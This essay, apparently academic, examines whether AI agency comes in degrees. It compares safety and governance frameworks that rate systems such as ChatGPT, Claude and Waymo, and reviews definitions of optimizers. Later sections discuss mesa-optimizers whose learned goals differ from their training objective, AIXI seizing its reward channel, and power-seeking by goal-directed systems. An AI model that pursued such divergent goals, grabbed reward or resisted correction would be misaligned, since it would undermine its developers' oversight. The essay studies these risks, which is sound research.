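Average ratings of 47 or 59 look like evidence that people attribute agency by degrees. But an average of 50 can arise because everyone answers about 50, or because half the people answer 0 and the other half 100. The spread of the answers can help to distinguish these cases. If ratings from 0 to 100 have an average m of 50 or less and a single peak, their standard deviation σ cannot exceed a certain limit:

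$$\sigma \le \sqrt{\tfrac{200}{3}\,m - m^2}$$

In Carro and Lagnado's fourth study, 81 people rated how much blame the AI deserved for obeying a criminal user. The average rating was 49.2. With that average, ratings that had a single peak could have a standard deviation of at most 29.3. The actual standard deviation was 35.6, and chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large with 81 people, so the ratings must have been concentrated in at least two places. Some participants probably thought of the AI as a tool that deserves little blame and others as an accomplice that deserves a lot, so few of them may have held a view close to the average.

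ChatGPT's intelligence scores, by contrast, had a standard deviation of 25, well below the corresponding limit of about 32. This is compatible with a single broad peak but doesn't prove there was one. Each score is also an average of ten answers, which could hide a mixture of firm yeses and firm noes. For consciousness, many people chose the bottom of the scale, labelled "clearly does not have conscious experiences", and the remaining 57 per cent gave higher ratings that averaged about 37.

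The answers in Carro and Lagnado's study had two peaks, which suggests disagreement between people more than a shared concept that comes in degrees. But each person answered only once, so we can't tell how firmly they held their views. Researchers could ask the same people again a month later, as McCloskey and Glucksberg did for categories such as fruit and furniture, to see how many had changed sides.

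### Ratings of minds and facts about agents

The scales may also produce some of the intermediate answers. People who have to choose a number from 0 to 6 can do so, just as people could rate odd numbers. To find out whether people think agency itself comes in degrees, researchers would have to ask them directly whether something can be partly an agent.

Survey answers describe the public's concept of agency, however many people agree, and that concept may be graded even if agency is not. Colombatto and colleagues note that the public's beliefs about the minds of AI systems often differ from those of experts. If "agent" is like "game", experts could hardly overrule the public, and a divided public would mean that some cases have no settled answer. If it is like "dog", the ratings of ChatGPT don't settle whether it is an agent, just as a survey wouldn't settle whether whales are fish.

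## Dimensions of agency in AI safety and governance writing

People who write about the risks of AI have to decide how to treat ChatGPT. When a chatbot does harm, it is often because a user acts on its answers, for example by running malicious code it wrote. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic AI systems, points out that a more agentic system can do the harm itself, for example by hacking websites.

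Many writers on AI safety and governance now list several properties that come in degrees and describe a system by how much of each it has, instead of asking whether it is an agent.

### Five lists

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked when an AI system might seek power because power would help it reach its goals. He meant the system's own goals, which may differ from what its designers trained it to do well. Insects, for example, support complex societies by instinct, without understanding what their behaviour achieves. Ngo thought that goal-directedness involves six abilities:

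- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices take account of effects far away and far in the future.
- Coherence: it is unified in carrying out the plan it judges best.
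- Flexibility: it changes its plans as circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of the traits on Ngo's list. A GPS navigator is slightly consequentialist, because it sends drivers around traffic jams. Ngo offered the list as a starting point and did not claim it was precise or complete.

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) likewise avoid a binary definition of agency and name four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which it affects the world without a human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if designed or trained to achieve a particular measurable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend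 on one another or looks far ahead. For example, someone reviewing a body of research with a search engine must type the queries, choose the papers and write the text, whereas a more agentic system could do all of this given only the topic.

In the same year, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which defines a system's "agenticness" as the degree to which it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". They divide agenticness into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. They see no clear line between agents and systems like OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

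In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung seeks an account of agency that also covers animals. He uses five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, by which he means acting for reasons. All living things are goal-directed to some degree, since even bacteria avoid harmful substances. Planning takes more intelligence, and his minimal animal example is the scrub jay. Humans are his only clear example of intentionality.

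*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science and identifies four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Its framework is the only one of the five with numbered levels, which run from 0 to 5 on each dimension.

The table groups the dimensions by subject. The matches are rough, because the writers define similar words differently.

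| Subject | Ngo | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Dung | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing goals | Consequentialism | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity |
| Working without direction | – | Underspecification | Independent execution | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Affecting the world | – | Directness of impact | – | Efficacy | Efficacy |
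| Looking ahead | Planning, scale | Long-term planning | Part of environmental complexity | Planning | Part of goal complexity |
| Adapting | Flexibility | – | Adaptability | Part of autonomy | Part of goal complexity |
| Range of tasks | – | – | Part of goal complexity | – | Generality |
| Inner organisation | Self-awareness, coherence | – | – | Intentionality | – |

All five lists include goals and some form of looking ahead. They differ most on the role of the mind. Ngo and Dung both care about what goes on inside a system, though for different reasons, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explicitly say that an agent doesn't need human-like mental states.

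### What recurs, and what regulators use

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviews 21 peer-reviewed works and lists which of them mention each of eight attributes of agentic AI. Counting the entries gives 16 works for goal complexity, 15 for autonomy, 14 each for adaptability and interaction with the environment, 13 for learning, 9 each for improving workflows and working with other agents, and 1 for temporal coherence (using memory to stay consistent over time).

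Seventeen of the 21 works appear in that list, and no attribute belongs to all 17. The definitions of "agent" therefore seem to have a family resemblance, whether or not agents do. But this is weak evidence even about the definitions. Raji and Bashir count only goal complexity in Chan and colleagues' four-part list, although directness of impact, which is also on it, is close to autonomy. They also say they could infer some attributes from works that don't list them, so more works may include goal complexity and autonomy than they counted.

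Three of the four works missing from the list are about law. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, called the principal, and owes that person loyalty. An estate agent is an agent in this sense because of her relationship to the seller, regardless of how well she plans. Writers on AI governance often use "agent" both in this sense and in the sense that depends on abilities such as planning.

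Regulators have said little about what an agent is. Raji and Bashir know of only one official framework devoted to agentic AI, which Singapore released in January 2026 for organisations that build or use such systems. It defines agentic AI as systems that can plan over several steps to achieve specified objectives, "using AI agents". It says that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent", but that agents usually have some degree of independent planning and action over several steps toward a user's goal. Because "usually" allows exceptions and "some degree" allows variation, this reads more like a description of typical agents than a classical definition. Raji and Bashir also cite one author who found no clear legal definition as of the end of 2025, and another who considers the European Union's AI Act vague about what counts as an AI agent.

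Researchers have begun to use the published dimensions as if they were definitions. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions to define agents built on language models, then checked more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks for such agents. *The AI Agent Index* traces the new risks of agentic systems to Chan and colleagues' four characteristics.

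### Four profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 0 a system can only do what its principal dictates, and at level 5 it does everything without oversight. On the goal complexity scale, a system at level 0 has no goal. At level 1 it pursues a single goal directly, at level 2 it pursues one through a complex sequence of actions, and at level 3 it breaks the goal into subgoals. At level 4 it must balance many subgoals, and at level 5 it generates goals without limit. Generality rises from no tasks (0) to one task (1), a group of related tasks (2), several different kinds of task (3), most human cognitive tasks (4) and all of them (5).

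Efficacy combines two things: how much a system can change its environment, and what kind of environment that is. A simulated environment is something like a computer game. In a mediated one the system affects the world only through people, and in a physical one it acts on objects itself. A system that can only observe has an efficacy of 0. For all others, the published levels follow a simple rule:

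$$E = i + e$$

Here i is 1, 2 or 3 for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact, and e is 0, 1 or 2 for a simulated, mediated or physical environment. A system with intermediate impact in a physical environment, for example, has an efficacy of 4.

They rated four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
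| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, chooses its moves without help but can affect nothing outside the game. ChatGPT-3.5 can discuss almost anything but needs a person to start each task and check the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, can operate a computer with the right tools. A Waymo car drives itself through traffic but does nothing else. The ratings are out of date, since even the Claude model is from 2024, but they are still useful for testing the method.

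Writers who use the same dimensions can rate the same system differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for autonomy because it composes its answers by itself, and a 2 for efficacy because its answers influence people. Dung says ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it does nothing until prompted. Dung also says a language model that only produces text lacks even minimal efficacy, because a person has to act on the text. The three writers agree about how the chatbot works but disagree about what "autonomy" and "efficacy" should measure.

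### Which is more of an agent?

Claude is rated at least as high as AlphaGo on all four dimensions and higher on three, so anyone who accepts the ratings and thinks that every dimension counts toward agency must rank Claude above AlphaGo. For the same reason, they must also rank Claude above ChatGPT-3.5 and the Waymo car above AlphaGo.

The other three pairs are different. The Waymo car is higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy and lower on generality. As with the bacterium and the chess program, their order depends on how much each feature counts. The table scores them as a prototype model would, with two sets of weights that each add up to 1:

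| Weights | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Waymo car |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 on each dimension | 3.25 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 on autonomy, 0.1 on efficacy, 0.3 on goal complexity, 0.5 on generality | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The Waymo car is more of an agent with the first set of weights, and Claude is more of an agent with the second. In general, the difference between their scores is

$$S_{\text{Waymo}} - S_{\text{Claude}} = w_A + w_E - w_G$$

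where the three terms on the right are the weights of autonomy, efficacy and generality. Goal complexity drops out because the two have the same rating. The car comes out ahead whenever autonomy and efficacy together count for more than generality.

Some rankings are harder to reverse. AlphaGo is one level above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, but one level below it on both efficacy and goal complexity and two levels below it on generality. AlphaGo scores higher overall only if the weight on autonomy exceeds the sum of the weights on efficacy and goal complexity plus twice the weight on generality. Weights of 0.7 on autonomy and 0.1 on each of the others, which few people would choose, give AlphaGo a score of 2.5 and ChatGPT-3.5 a score of 2.2.

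One could try to turn this into a degree, as Kamp and Partee did for vague words when they counted the acceptable places to draw a boundary. If we draw the weights at random, with every combination equally likely, the Waymo car scores higher than Claude in three quarters of cases, and AlphaGo scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 in one twelfth. But treating all combinations as equally likely is itself a decision about how much each dimension should count, and someone who thinks generality has little to do with agency would reject it.

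There is a fact about which of two systems is more of an agent only if there is a fact about how to weight the dimensions of agency, and it is hard to see what would settle that. Computer scientists, biologists and lawyers use the word "agent" for different purposes, and ordinary speakers have never had to compare a driverless car with a chatbot. Dung accepts that asking which of two systems has more agency is not always meaningful, because one may be more agentic in some respects and the other in other respects.

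One could resist this conclusion by arguing that one dimension is decisive and the others are only signs of it, or that the purpose of the comparison fixes the weights. A safety regulator, for example, might weight each dimension by how much it adds to expected harm, which would give a definite ranking. But that would rank systems by danger, so the order of a bacterium and a bomb disposal robot would not show which is more of an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale already does some of this, since it ranks environments partly by how much they matter to human life and well-being. A Go program therefore gets little credit for mastering an environment that matters less.

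Ranking systems on several dimensions doesn't always produce conflicting results. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) compares five systems on three scales: how a system generates actions, how well it models their outcomes, and how it adapts.

| System | Action generation | Outcome model | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reacts to the current temperature | None | None |
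| Language model | Uses the state of the conversation | Correlations | Adjusts to context |
| Driverless car | Uses an estimated state of the car and road | Effects of its own actions | Adjusts to context |
| Robotic gripper | Uses an estimated position of the object | Effects of its own actions | Updates its own parameters |
| Human | Uses flexible knowledge and beliefs | Imagined alternatives | Reflects on how it learns |

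Each system scores at least as high as the one above it on all three scales, so the order is the same however the scales are weighted. The order may still be wrong, since many people would hesitate to call a robotic gripper more of an agent than a language model. Someone who added generality as a fourth scale would no longer have to rank the gripper higher.

### Enough features or some of each

Lists of dimensions look like cluster accounts, but they can also be definitions. On a cluster account, a high level on one dimension can make up for a zero on another. On a multidimensional definition, an agent must have some amount of every feature. If x₁ to xₙ are a system's levels, a simple version of each is

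$$\text{cluster: } \sum_i w_i x_i \ge t \qquad\qquad \text{definition: } x_i \ge m_i \text{ for every } i$$

where t is a threshold for the total and the m's are minimum levels. (The first formula is a cluster account only if no weight is so large that one feature becomes necessary.) Suppose that we set both standards at 3. If an agent needs an average of at least 3, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Waymo car both qualify. If it needs at least 3 on every dimension, only Claude does, because the car's 2 for generality disqualifies it.

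Miehling and colleagues say a system has functional agency if it can generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. All three abilities are required, and each comes in degrees. A thermostat acts toward an objective, but it doesn't qualify because it has no model of outcomes and cannot adapt. So a framework can treat agency as a spectrum and still have necessary and sufficient conditions.

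Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their four dimensions constitutive properties of AI agency. They say that something without a goal, or without any influence on an environment, is not an agent, which makes at least two features necessary. They are less clear about the other two, autonomy and generality. Their general description of AI agents mentions action "across multiple domains", which seems to exclude AlphaGo, yet they call AlphaGo a specialised AI agent and give it the lowest level of generality above zero.

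Dung does not require an agent to have every feature. He says that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate with their eyes but cannot otherwise move, are agents who lack efficacy. This only partly conflicts with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account, because they count influence through other people as efficacy and such patients can ask for things. The accounts differ over a patient who thinks and plans but can no longer communicate at all. Dung could still count her as an agent, whereas a rule that an agent must be able to influence its surroundings would exclude her, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose that rule only for AI systems.

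Ngo's list also allows an agent to lack some features, since he thought that an agent lacking either planning or consequentialism could run a question-answering system. Neither he nor Dung says how many features are enough for agency. Their accounts give profiles of features. To turn them into cluster accounts, someone would have to specify which combinations are sufficient, as Gaut's account of art requires.

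The other two are scales without a rule for membership. For Chan and colleagues, having more of the characteristics makes a system more of an agent. The formula that Shavit and colleagues use for agenticness runs its parts together, which suggests that a system needs some of each to be highly agentic, but they don't say that a system with a zero on one part would have no agenticness. (Ngo himself later came to write about agents as clusters.)

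### Overlap, levels and cut-offs

Critics can object that the dimensions are not separate. If Waymo required a remote operator to approve each movement of its cars, autonomy would fall because the cars would need permission, and efficacy would fall because they would affect the road only through a person's decision. A total score would count one change twice. OpenAI's list has a similar problem. Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is distinct from the generality of a system's capabilities, but their goal complexity includes the range of goals a system can achieve, and their example of environmental complexity is a program that can play any board game instead of only chess.

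Chan and colleagues use this kind of objection themselves to explain why autonomy is not on their list. They think autonomy mixes phenomena that they want to keep apart. It corresponds most closely to directness of impact but overlaps with the other three characteristics. They say that many factory robots work for long periods without an operator and yet have no agency, because the robots affect only the product they are making. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) also warns against confusing agency with autonomy, which it describes as freedom to act without full human supervision. But the factory robot is a problem for the list too. It affects the world without a human in between, so it should have at least a little agency if each characteristic adds some. It can have none only if agency requires a minimum that the list doesn't state.

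Dung grants that his dimensions are partly related. All living things have some goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, so these three do little to distinguish one animal from another. He keeps them because some artificial systems lack one or more of them. Experiments are needed to determine whether such features occur separately in language models. If they do, the overlap would matter less.

The levels can also be criticized as arbitrary. Adding up ratings assumes that every step is the same size, so moving from one task to a group of related tasks counts as much as moving from related tasks to very different ones. If each step in generality counted for one more than the step before, levels 0 to 5 would be worth 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. With equal weights, Claude's total would then be 16 and the Waymo car's 15, reversing their order with the same ratings and weights. Efficacy relies on the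 same assumption, since the rule E = i + e treats a move from a mediated to a physical environment as worth exactly one step of impact.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel concede much of this. They describe their efficacy levels as rough guides for use in advance, say that the relative weights of the three environments may need to change from case to case, and suggest adding speed, scale or reversibility. They also propose two measurements that could replace judgement. One is "empowerment", a number between 0 and 1 for how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later sense. The other is the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by how long they take people. These would make the ratings more consistent, but turning a measurement into levels still requires cut-offs. For empowerment they propose 0.33 and 0.67, which divide the scale into thirds for no stated reason beyond convenience.

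A lawyer might object that degrees of agency don't help because a rule either applies to a system or does not. People who use the frameworks often reintroduce a threshold between agentic and non-agentic systems. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, say that agenticness varies in degree with goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and autonomy, nearly the same list as OpenAI's. They draw ChatGPT and an image-processing model as shapes on a chart of these four dimensions. They also say that ChatGPT alone is not agentic, but they don't specify what level on the chart would make it so.

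Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's better answer is to attach rules to each dimension separately. A system with an autonomy level of 1 might need only periodic review, while one at level 4 might need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Efficacy would determine how strict the safety requirements are, with the strictest for systems that act on the physical world. Goal complexity would affect how to check that a system is doing what people want, because a long plan is harder to compare with a good example than a summary is. Generality would help decide whether the rules should cover one industry or many.

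Regulators would still have to set thresholds, such as when a system needs continuous monitoring instead of periodic review. But each threshold would concern one property, so they would not have to decide whether a driverless car is more of an agent than a chatbot with tools. Cities already regulate cars this way, with charges based on emissions and separate length limits in car parks.

This approach requires keeping the profiles up to date. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same language model can have very different profiles depending on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and memory. Tools raise its efficacy, and memory lets it pursue longer-term goals. They recommend reassessing each deployment regularly, and leave open when a changed system should count as a different agent.

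## Examples and contrast cases in arguments about optimizers

Regulators can rate existing AI systems, but future systems can't be rated yet, so people who worry about them often reason from examples. A common argument is that humans pursue their own goals in circumstances their ancestors never faced, and a future AI system might resemble humans in the ways that matter and so might do the same. Many people who make these arguments use "optimizer" where others would use "agent". An optimizer is roughly something that steers toward outcomes that score well by some standard, and writers have tried to define the term precisely in several ways.

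### From a typical case to a new one

Someone who knows that robins have feathers, wings and beaks, and that they fly, will expect an unfamiliar creature with feathers, wings and a beak to fly too. The psychologist Lance Rips found in 1975 that people generalize more readily from typical cases. They were more willing to conclude that the ducks on an island would catch a disease the robins had than that the robins would catch a disease the ducks had.

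The inference fails for ostriches, which have feathers, wings and a beak but are too heavy for their wings to lift. To argue well from an example, one therefore has to identify which features produce the predicted feature and show that the new case has them. Contrast cases, which resemble things that have the property under discussion but plainly lack it, help with this. Nagel's marble in a bowl is one.

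### Internal search and the bottle cap

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A program that compares routes and picks the shortest is an optimizer. So is the procedure that trains a neural network, because it searches for weights (the numbers that determine how the network responds) that produce few errors.

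"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a bottle cap as its contrast case. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't search for anything. A person searched among possible designs and chose this one. According to the paper, a network that classifies images is usually like the cap, because training has shaped it to make few errors but it does no searching of its own. However, a network could also learn to search. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the training procedure that produced it the base optimizer. It illustrates the difference by treating evolution as a base optimizer that produced both plants, which follow inherited rules, and human brains, which search for ways to get what people want.

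The bottle cap example comes from Abram Demski and Daniel Filan. Filan's 2018 post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* uses it against definitions on which a system optimizes for something if there would be much less of that thing were the system missing or behaving randomly. Without the cap, the water in the bottle would probably spill or evaporate, so the cap would count as an optimizer. Filan thought his other example, his liver, was stronger. If it were missing or behaved very differently, he would die and stop earning money, but it isn't trying to increase his bank balance.

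He later found examples of the opposite problem. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a kind of case Harry Frankfurt used to discuss moral responsibility. Suppose one robot stacks boxes while another stands by, ready to stack them in the same way if the first one stops. The boxes would end up in a stack even without the first robot, so the definition implies that the first robot isn't optimizing for stacked boxes, although it does all the stacking.

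Filan wants a definition that people could apply by examining how a system works, without running it. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had developed one. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer", which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one. Internal search also comes in degrees, and a program that compares two options and takes the better one does very little of it.

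### Balls, trees and a square root

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, looks at whole systems and doesn't try to find the part that does the optimizing. For him, an optimizing system tends to move from any of a large set of starting states toward a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. One of his examples is a program that computes the square root of two. It keeps an estimate x and repeatedly replaces it with

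$$x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2 - 2)$$

For positive x, this step lowers an estimate that is too high and raises one that is too low. If someone overwrites a 1.3 with a 1.7 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed their data mid-run.

Flint stresses that such systems recover only within limits. If this program starts at 100, its next estimate is about −3,900 and the one after that is more than 200 million, so each estimate overshoots by more than the last.

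A tree is an optimizing system in Flint's sense, because it grows toward its full size from many starting states and recovers from the loss of branches. A ball in a valley is a weak optimizing system, since a fence across the slope would stop it. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the fence, so the system can recover from more disturbances. Flint sees a continuous gradient between the ball alone and the ball with the robot. His contrast cases are moving billiard balls, which come to rest somewhere else if someone nudges one, and a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push. A bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there.

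These conditions are close to Nagel's plasticity and persistence, and they apply to the same marbles. Nagel saw this as a problem, but Flint accepts it because optimization comes in degrees. So an optimizing system isn't necessarily an agent, as Flint's example of the tree shows. He suggests that being easy to redirect may be closer to agency. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it push the ball to a different place, while no tiny change to the valley would send the ball elsewhere. A tree is in between, because someone would have to change the genes in all its cells at once to give its leaves a different shape.

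### Bits of optimization power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures how small a target something hits. Given an order of preference over the possible outcomes, we count those that are at least as good as the one that happened:

$$\text{optimization power} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the actual one}}$$

Ten books can stand on a shelf in 3,628,800 orders. If someone wants alphabetical order and gets it, only one order is that good, so the result represents about 21.8 bits of optimization. If she would have liked reverse alphabetical order just as much, two orders are that good and the figure falls to 20.8.

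The measure depends on knowing the preferences. If we toss a coin 30 times, we get one of about a billion sequences, and a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would have exerted 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky says we should assume such a mind exists only if doing so shortens our description of events. Here it doesn't, because specifying which sequence the mind wanted takes as many bits as writing down the sequence.

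His contrast case is a coin that always lands heads. Saying that the coin wants to land heads adds nothing. His typical case, from another essay, is a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive even though you can't predict the turns.

This makes the boundary depend on how much the observer knows, as in Dennett's account, and Yudkowsky accepts that. Filan objects that someone with a program's source code can often work out exactly what it will do, yet the program may still be optimizing.

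An improbable outcome isn't always evidence of an optimizer. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagines knowing that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits of optimization. A 10-bit outcome would then be evidence against an optimizer, although only one random outcome in 1,024 would be at least as good.

### A robot that only twitches

Some arguments for expecting dangerous AI start from consistency. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. She can trade her apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, which leaves her with the same fruit and three cents less. Coherence arguments use such cases to support the claim that anything that avoids sure losses must act as if it maximizes expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. Many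 people inferred that a very capable AI system would pursue goals and be dangerously good at it.

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, replies that everything maximizes some utility function. Take any system and any history h of what it has observed and done, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the system would do } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

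Suppose a utility function awards one point for each step on which behavior matches what a given system actually does. Over 100 steps the system scores 100, and anything that behaves differently even once scores less. A robot that only twitches is therefore a perfect maximizer, and so is one that acts at random. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about bricks, which perfectly fulfil the objective of behaving like a brick.

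Shah admits that he relies on "fuzzy intuitions" about which things are goal-directed. His argument depends only on the judgement that a twitching robot is not goal-directed, which hardly anyone would dispute. The robot is a safer contrast case than Bedau's more elaborate pendulums.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a 2019 reply, accepts that every object maximizes some utility function but argues that the right test is whether an observer would do well to model the object as a maximizer. Learning that the robot maximizes "twitching exactly as it does" doesn't help us predict its next twitch. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, weakens the original conclusion to the claim that coherence pushes systems toward goal-directedness. For her, the preferences that matter are those a system actually has, not those an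 observer can construct to fit its behaviour.

One could also object that most of Shah's utility functions are too complicated for any real system to have. A system that makes 300 yes-or-no observations can have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ histories, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nothing could store a separate arbitrary response to each. But the twitching robot doesn't need such a list, because a random number generator can drive its motors.

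### AIXI

Other arguments start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reasoner. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program counts four times as much as a 12-bit one. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build AIXI because its calculation would never end.

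Some writers argue that AIXI would seize control of the channel through which its reward arrives, since that would bring more reward than anything else. Shah thinks this is a problem with maximizing reward in particular. He cites Daniel Dewey's point that the problem disappears if a system judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it has before the change. Moreover, the argument applies to a trained network only if the network calculates expected rewards. Training uses rewards to adjust the weights, but the finished network may not receive or predict any rewards when it runs.

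### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies the definitions of Hubinger and colleagues, Flint, and Yudkowsky, in that order, to ten cases. Some verdicts are the writers' own, and the rest come from applying their definitions.

| Case | Searches internally | Moves from many states to few | Hits a small preferred target | Same verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person building a house | Yes | Yes, with the site and materials | Yes | Yes |
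| Square-root program | Yes | Yes | Doubtful: "it prints 1.414" is simpler | No |
| Tree | No: follows inherited rules | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Ball in a valley | No | Yes, weakly | No: gravity is simpler | No |
| Bottle cap | No | No | No: "a rigid lid" is simpler | Yes |
| Liver, as a way to make money | No | No answer: it is only part of a system | Possibly | No |
| Image classifier | Not usually | No | Unclear | Unclear |
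| Evolution | Doubtful: nothing represents fitness | Probably | Yes: organisms are very improbable | No |
| AIXI | Yes | No: it can't be a physical system | Yes, in theory | No |
| Twitching robot | No | No | No | Yes |

All ten cases would count as maximizing some utility function. The other definitions agree clearly only on the person, the bottle cap and the twitching robot. Hubinger and colleagues call evolution a base optimizer, but their definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and natural selection doesn't represent fitness anywhere.

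The disagreements matter when an argument combines definitions. Evidence that a network reliably reaches the same outcome from many starting points would show that it is part of an optimizing system in Flint's sense, but not that it searches through plans, which arguments based on Hubinger and colleagues' definition require.

### From human beings to trained networks

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate how a mesa-optimizer could go wrong. To a first approximation, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes. But people generally don't care how common their genes are, and some choose not to have children. By analogy, training might produce a network that pursues something other than what its developers trained it to do. The argument applies several human features to the network, and each feature needs different conditions.

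| Feature of human beings | What it would take for a trained network to share it |
|---|---|
| A process selected them by a criterion | Nothing more, since training does this |
| They search for ways to reach their goals | Varied tasks, and enough capacity to search |
| Their goals differ from the criterion | Training in which a different goal earned equally good scores |
| They keep their goals in new surroundings | A stable objective, and abilities that still work there |
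| Evolution can't correct them during their lives | Developers who can't or don't monitor and retrain it |

Hubinger and colleagues support the second row with a small mathematical model. Suppose a network has to deal with N kinds of situation, each of which needs completely different behaviour. Training can spread its effort P across all of them, or use some of it to build a network that searches for good behaviour when it runs. If x is the amount of optimization that the network does in each situation, and f(x) is the cost of building that ability, the total for each situation is

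$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives a toy model in which training has P units of optimization power to spread across the kinds of situation a network faces. Making the network do x units of search itself in each situation uses up f(x) of them. Suppose, for illustration, that P is 100 and f(x) is x². With two kinds of situation, a network that doesn't search gets 50 units in each, and the best one that does gets 50.5, so searching hardly helps. With 20 kinds, the network that doesn't search gets 5, while one with an x of 10 gets 10. Fixed rules are enough for noughts and crosses, but a varied environment favours search. The paper acknowledges that the model makes many questionable assumptions. The model also doesn't show that training would find such a network, because half of a search procedure may be no better than none.

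The example in the third row is a system trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. A system that aims for doors and one that aims for red things get the same score in training. If developers then put them in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, only the first still goes to the door. This step assumes that the system has an objective that stays the same in the new maze, but not that it resembles a human being. The system could instead fail there and wander about, which would be less dangerous than skilfully collecting the wrong thing.

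Evolution and training also differ in ways that could block the inference. Evolution selects DNA, which builds a brain indirectly, while training adjusts a network's weights directly. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the indirect route favours compact solutions such as a general ability to search. Later experiments strongly suggest that networks of the kind behind chatbots sometimes internally run something like gradient descent, a simple method of optimization, although some people had concluded that search would be very hard for networks to learn. Most of these internal procedures serve prediction, so they show that the second row is possible but not that a network has aims in the world.

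By 2025, there were models that wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering, which some people regarded as a search for the best answer. Critics of the comparison with evolution replied that developers can train a model on its reasoning, while evolution has no access to what an organism thinks or perceives. This weakens the last row of the table, but only if developers check the reasoning and it reflects what the model is doing.

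Hubinger and colleagues call evolution an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. It shows that selection can produce something that pursues goals other than the selection criterion, but because it is one case, it can't show how often this happens.

### Starting from a different example

Someone who starts from a chess program may reach the opposite conclusion. Chess programs search far ahead and beat every human player, but nobody has seen one try to shut down other programs to get more memory. Navigation software also plans, but a driver carries out its plans. If we infer what future systems will do from whichever optimizer seems most typical, the choice of example may determine the conclusion. Similarly, in the exemplar model, remembering one more bacterium as an agent changed whether a thermostat counted as one.

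To settle this, we have to ask why the chess program leaves other programs alone, not which example is more typical. The likely reason is that it searches only through chess moves, a limit that doesn't apply to a system that can also run commands and send messages. The objective matters too, since a system whose objective concerns only the board has little reason to affect anything else.

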